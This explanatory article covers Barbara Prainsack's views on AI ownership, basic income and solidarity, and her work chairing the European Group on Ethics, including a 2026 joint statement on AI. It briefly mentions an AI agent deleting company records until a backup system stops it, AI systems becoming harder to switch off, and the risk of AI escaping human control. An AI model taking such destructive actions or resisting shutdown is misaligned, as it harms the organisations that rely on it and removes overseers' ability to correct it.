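Prainsack's comments on AI are mostly about who owns and controls it. In the Berlin conversation, she called for publicly owned language models and found it "astounding" that so many states rely on private systems they neither control nor understand. She thought European regulators focused too much on fair competition between companies and too little on democratic control of the underlying technology. She also wanted publicly owned digital spaces to counter fake news and online hate, because platforms that profit from outrage have little reason to remove it.

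She disagrees with the view that digital technology changes everything, which she calls "digital exceptionalism". She told Pfeffer that people often use the technology for things they wanted to do anyway, such as keeping in touch with others or expressing disapproval of them.

In November 2025 she returned to the subject in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* with *Die stille Entmachtung durch Algorithmen* ("The quiet disempowerment by algorithms"). Prainsack and Wagenaar (2025) started from a common annoyance, that people who contact any company with a question end up talking to a bot. They also saw this as a danger to democracy, because it raises the question of who is in charge, "Menschen oder Maschinen" (people or machines).

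These statements contain little about the risk that an advanced AI system might escape human control, or about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Pfeffer raised the subject directly in Berlin, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell on machines that change themselves in ways people cannot follow, and Alan Turing's prediction that machines would eventually take control. He added that a few large companies hold political control over AI. Prainsack took up the political point, first commenting on intellectual property and then calling for public investment and ownership.

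Prainsack has framed her proposals as a matter of democracy, but they are also relevant to AI safety, because public ownership could affect how carefully developers work and who can order them to stop. It would not solve the technical problem of control, since a state can lose control of an AI system just as a company can.

She has also written a German-language book on data. The University of Bonn (2025) announced *Datenschlussverkauf: Solidarität in der digitalen Welt* ("Solidarity in the Digital World") for 2026, and the newspaper junge Welt has since put it on a reading list. The main title is a pun on the German word for a clearance sale.

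### Work, care and basic income

Prainsack has also written about work and the welfare state, mostly in German. *Vom Wert des Menschen* ("On the Value of Human Beings", 2020) argues for an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She published *Wofür wir arbeiten* ("What We Work For") in 2023 and, with Margit Appel, *Arbeit – Care – Grundeinkommen* ("Work – Care – Basic Income") in 2024. The English book from this period, *The Pandemic Within* (2021), written with Hendrik Wagenaar, is about policymaking after COVID-19.

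These four titles point to the value of people and of care, much of which is unpaid. None mentions automation, although many supporters of a basic income argue that people will need one when machines take their jobs. A case for basic income based on the value of people and care would hold even if AI destroyed few jobs.

### *States of Solidarity*

*States of Solidarity: How to Build a Society*, published by Oxford University Press on 5 February 2026, brings together Prainsack's work on welfare, democracy and technology. She argues that modern societies have debated justice and fair institutions at length but neglected solidarity. The summary of a podcast about the book (Wagenaar, Prainsack and Andrews, *States of Solidarity*) describes solidarity as the ties that bind people "beyond kinship, love, or friendship". Where these ties weaken, people trust one another less and find it harder to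 act together on shared problems.

The book applies this idea to the environmental crisis, the loss of democratic control over the economy, and digital change, including the spread of AI. According to the publisher's synopsis, which the bookseller Easons reproduces, Prainsack argues that dominant narratives and technical complexity often keep people from acting together. She sees more hope in grassroots movements and ends by describing a "good state" that supports solidarity and puts care and economic justice first.

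Public services are central to such a state. In Berlin, Prainsack explained that people pay into a solidarity-based health system according to what they can afford and receive care according to what they need. Private insurers charge according to individual risk. In *What democracy needs*, a video interview from the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina, she and the legal scholar Elisabeth Holzleithner called cuts to health care and education short-sighted. They also want schools to teach solidarity.

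Solidarity can be harmful or exclude people, as Prainsack noted in earlier work, and this is a difficulty for the argument. A state that strengthens the ties between citizens could make life harder for those it does not count as citizens. Prainsack told Pfeffer that the moral question is which criteria determine who belongs, and who sets them. The same question arises for data solidarity whenever a company has to share its profits with "the public", because many of the people whose data it uses may live in other countries.

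## Ethics advice to the Austrian government and the European Commission

Prainsack has advised public authorities on ethics for most of her career. In 2009 she joined the Austrian Bioethics Commission, whose members come from medicine, law, philosophy and other fields. It advises the federal government, formally through the chancellor, and its opinions are not binding. In 2020 it published an opinion on how doctors should work when big data and AI are used in decisions that once depended on their own experience. Prainsack had discussed similar questions three years earlier in *Personalized Medicine*, but the opinion is the whole commission's, so it is not a guide to her personal views.

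From 2015 to 2017, Prainsack sat on the ethics group that advised Home Office ministers on the United Kingdom's National DNA Database. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Britain violated the right to private life by keeping the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. In 2017, the government extended the group's remit to other biometric data, such as facial images, and renamed it the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group.

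### How the European Group on Ethics works

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) dates from 1991 and at first advised the European Commission only on biotechnology. It has since also covered animal cloning for food, doping in sport, surveillance and energy. Prainsack, its chair, described the group's task in a 2024 set of slides, *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, as advising on how EU policies should take account of ethics, society and fundamental rights as technology advances. The group gives this advice to the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU.

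The group has 15 members, and its vice-chair Nils-Eric Sahlin said in 2022 that they came from as many countries. They are experts in law, philosophy, ethics and the natural and social sciences. A secretariat inside the Commission's research department supports them. A newer unit called SAEGE now collects evidence for them as well, and the three parts together form the Ethics Advice Mechanism. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact* sets out five steps from a request to a finished text:

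1. The group receives a request for advice or chooses a subject itself.
2. The secretariat works out exactly what the advice should cover.
3. SAEGE gathers research and analyses the ethical questions.
4. The members consider this material and agree on recommendations.
5. The group delivers its advice to policymakers and publishes it.

The European Group on Ethics publishes opinions, which are usually long reports, and shorter statements, which let it react quickly. It issued its first recommendations on COVID-19 in April 2020, according to EU Reporter's *New members of the European Group on Ethics*, and a full opinion on pandemic preparedness later that year. The Commission does not have to follow the group's opinions or statements.

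### Prainsack as member and chair

Prainsack has been a member since 2017. In January 2022 the Commission appointed 15 people for three years, and Academia Europaea reported this as a reappointment for her and for Sahlin, a Swedish professor of medical ethics. The University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack is the new Chair Elect* calls her a new member. The mistake probably comes from the Commission's announcement, which presented all 15 as new although some had already served.

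The group elected her chair in April 2022. The University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen extended her membership for another three years in February 2025, and still described her as chair. Sahlin was one of her two vice-chairs in the previous term and was also a vice-chair in November 2026. Nothing in the group's news from that autumn suggests a change of chair.

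During her membership, the group has also advised on the future of work, genome editing, values in European and global governance, crisis management, authoritarian populism, solar radiation modification (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), a just green transition and the value of nature. It is now preparing advice on science and democracy and on ultra-processed foods.

### AI and democracy, 2018 to 2023

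In March 2018, when Prainsack was an ordinary member, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies published its first general text on AI, the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*. The group described existing efforts to deal with the ethics of AI as "a patchwork of disparate initiatives". It called for a broad public debate about the values around which people want to organise society and the role technology should play in it. It put "autonomous" in quotation marks because, in the group's view, only human beings can be autonomous in the moral sense.

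The members also proposed ethical principles, including human dignity, responsibility and solidarity. The sole rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft, was the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, so the inclusion of solidarity was not necessarily Prainsack's doing. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a notice from his university, called the statement the cornerstone of the AI ethics guidelines that the EU was about to develop. Those guidelines were voluntary, but the AI Act has since turned many of the same concerns into legal duties, so the statement is now mainly of historical interest.

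Under Prainsack, the group returned to digital technology with *Democracy in the Digital Age*, an opinion of 21 June 2023. Von der Leyen had requested it at a time of populist and autocratic shifts in many countries. Prainsack handed it to Commission Vice-President Dubravka Šuica, according to the University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*. A year later, the group published a second opinion on democracy, about the threat from authoritarian populism.

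### Neuro-AI: governing more than data

On 8 September 2026 the group published the Ethics Advice Mechanism statement *Governing neuro-AI*. Neuro-AI is the group's term for systems that combine AI with devices that monitor or influence brain activity. Other bodies had already written about privacy and mental integrity in this field, so the statement concentrates on what the group calls neuro-AI infrastructures, which include the devices, cloud services, AI models and the flows of data between them, as well as the business practices and institutions that keep them running.

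The group reasons that data protection covers only part of what such systems can do. They might infer mental states that a person has not revealed, adapt to that person's reactions and influence what the person thinks or does next. The new reaction then feeds back into the system as data. The group compares the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models, which also draw on and shape their users' thoughts and preferences.

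Suppose a transport company gives its drivers headbands that detect tiredness. The drivers agree to the use of their brain signals for road safety. The manufacturer later trains a general model on the signals and sells it to firms that want to measure the attention of job applicants. An applicant may be turned down for a job because of a model built from other people's data. The drivers' consent does not protect the applicant, and neither does a rule that covers only the headband. A regulator who looked at the whole infrastructure would also examine the model, the contracts for its reuse and the hiring firm.

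The Austrian research portal's summary, *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), lists five recommendations. The group wants EU data protection law to define and protect neurodata and the inferences companies draw from it. It calls for responsible development of "brain foundation models", large models that are trained on brain data and can be adapted to many tasks. It wants people to be protected against disproportionate control when others use neurodata or inferences from it to make important decisions about them. The group also wants Europe to build its own capacity to govern neuro-AI in the public interest, and asks for a targeted review of how well existing EU law covers these systems.

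The argument about infrastructure is convincing for cases like the job applicant's, where the harm falls on someone outside the original exchange of data. But focusing on infrastructure makes responsibility harder to assign. A data protection authority knows which organisation holds a file, while an infrastructure may involve a dozen companies under several laws. The proposed review could reveal the gaps between those laws, though it would not by itself determine who has to close them.

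Regulators also risk making rules for abilities that do not exist yet. The group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses "remain unevenly developed", and says governance should be proportionate to both present systems and plausible future ones. This is sensible, but it leaves regulators to decide which predictions are plausible.

Prainsack made a similar point about data in general when she argued that individual control is not enough. The statement is a collective text, so the resemblance does not show that she wrote it.

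### The joint statement of November 2026

The group published its most important text on AI on 16 November 2026, in a joint statement with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors (GCSA). ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* explains that the GCSA belongs to the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism, which also includes a consortium of European academies. The Commission called a joint statement from the two groups unusual, though they had already worked together on the 2020 opinion about pandemics.

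#### Why existing safeguards fall short

In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. AI systems are becoming more capable, can act with less human involvement, and are spreading into government, essential services, critical infrastructure and crisis management. As people and institutions come to depend on these systems, failures can do more damage and the systems become harder to switch off. European governments also come to depend on the foreign companies that supply much of the technology.

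AI also changes so quickly that a law that takes years to draft may address systems that developers have already replaced. The groups nevertheless recommend that the EU enforce the AI Act and related laws effectively, resist outside pressure to weaken them, and update regulation as the technology develops, rather than start again. They call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI.

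The groups describe AI as "an exceptional technology" because of its speed and its effects on all areas of life. This is hard to reconcile with Prainsack's criticism of "digital exceptionalism". Both can be true if AI is exceptional in its speed while people still use it for familiar purposes, but the emphasis is clearly different. The statement is therefore poor evidence of Prainsack's own views on AI.

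#### Matching pace to risk

The groups would let lower-risk AI applications advance more quickly but require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

These three features do not always occur together. A program that suggests wording for a tourist brochure has none of them, and its owner can withdraw it the same day. A system that recommends cancer treatments carries a high risk even if a doctor makes every decision. An AI agent that moves money between accounts may handle small sums, but it acts without asking, and the money may be gone before anyone notices. A government that replaces its entire benefits office with an AI system cannot easily go back once the experienced staff have left.

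Reversibility is the most useful of the three because it gives officials a way to proceed when they do not know how large a risk is. They can start with one office, keep the old system running and expand only if the results are good. The AI Act already requires the Commission, before it adds a use to the high-risk list, to consider whether people can correct or reverse a system's results. This is only one of several factors in the Act, and the joint statement gives it more weight.

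The approach fits deployment better than development. A company training a general-purpose model does not know every use customers will find for it, so nobody can classify it by application in advance. Regulators would have to test the model's abilities during development and set conditions for continuing. That requires much more access to companies than checking finished products does.

The joint statement endorses a "proportionate, risk-based approach" and sets the pace by risk. Prainsack might also have wanted public benefit to be a criterion, which she and Nikolaus Forgó found missing from the AI Act, but wanting a better law is compatible with wanting the current one enforced.

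#### Evaluation independent of the companies

The groups want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them and of non-European actors. A regulator without its own experts and equipment has to rely heavily on what a developer chooses to test and report. The developer knows the system best but loses money if a test delays its release. Independent evaluators could choose their own tests, repeat the company's and publish results the company dislikes.

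For this, the groups recommend investing in scientific expertise and testing infrastructure. Evaluators also need access to the models, which money alone does not guarantee. A team that can only type questions into a finished product may miss problems visible in the training data or the model's internal workings.

Independence from companies is also different from independence from other countries. A public institute in the United States or Japan might test a model rigorously and have no commercial interest in it. The groups want Europe to reduce its strategic dependencies but also call for international cooperation on safety. Both aims make sense if European institutes can check important results themselves and share their findings abroad. If every country did all its own testing, scarce experts would repeat one another's work.

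Tests before release cannot find every problem, so the groups also recommend continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses. In aviation, pilots report events that almost caused an accident, so airlines can fix the cause before anyone dies. For AI, a near miss might be a backup system stopping an agent from deleting a company's records. Companies have reason to hide such events, so a reporting system must either require reports by law or protect the people who make them.

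#### Whose agency?

The statement's title gives "safety, security and human agency" as the aims of governing AI. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from the Texas non-profit DG Humana, asks whose agency this means. It could be that of the organisation that runs a system, the employee who oversees it or the person whose life it affects.

DG Humana describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check an AI system's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds per person. The clerk may change any position on the list but cannot see what information the system ignored or how it produced its one-line explanations. The applicants have no part in the process, and the clerk's formal oversight gives nobody much protection.

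DG Humana based its commentary on the abstract and the Commission's news page, so it is better read as a good question for those implementing the advice than as a verdict on the full text. "Meaningful human oversight" would require at least enough time, relevant information and the authority to reject a result, and applicants would need a way to challenge the result.

### Influence and independence

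The Science for Policy podcast episode *Barbara Prainsack on ethics advice in a crisis* (2022) started from the premise that politicians making life-and-death decisions under pressure could benefit from ethicists as well as scientists. During a pandemic, for example, scientists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they cannot determine from the same data how much lost education is acceptable in return. Ethics advisers can show which values conflict and who would be worse off under each option.

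At a webinar described by the Ethics Advice Mechanism in November 2026, Sahlin recommended a "humble Socratic approach" to ethics advice, in which advisers ask policymakers what they need, admit gaps in knowledge and state their own values openly. The Estonian philosopher and member of parliament Margit Sutrop likewise said that advisers should help decision-makers examine the assumptions behind their choices. The joint statement on AI is more direct, since it specifies which laws the Commission should keep and what capacity it should build.

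The legal scholar Mariachiara Tallacchini criticized such advice in *Governing by Values* (2009), describing EU ethics as a soft tool with hard effects. Expert groups have no formal power, but their opinions can shape laws on contested moral questions without the public debate a parliament would provide. The EU's 1998 directive on biotechnology patents supports part of this argument, because it names the EGE as the body that evaluates the ethical aspects of biotechnology. Publishing the advice partly addresses this criticism, but citizens still don't elect the advisers.

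A separate concern is that the group's members might avoid conclusions the Commission would dislike, even without anyone asking them to, because its president appoints them, its institutions request much of their work, and its staff coordinate the drafting. The timing of the joint statement also invites suspicion. On 16 September 2026, von der Leyen called for pacing the most advanced AI models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The two groups recommended matching pace to risk exactly two months later.

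The advisers may have reached the same view independently, or influenced the president before they published, so this does not show that they were following her. The groups' warning against compromising existing legislation is evidence that they were not, since it came within a year of the Commission's proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act.
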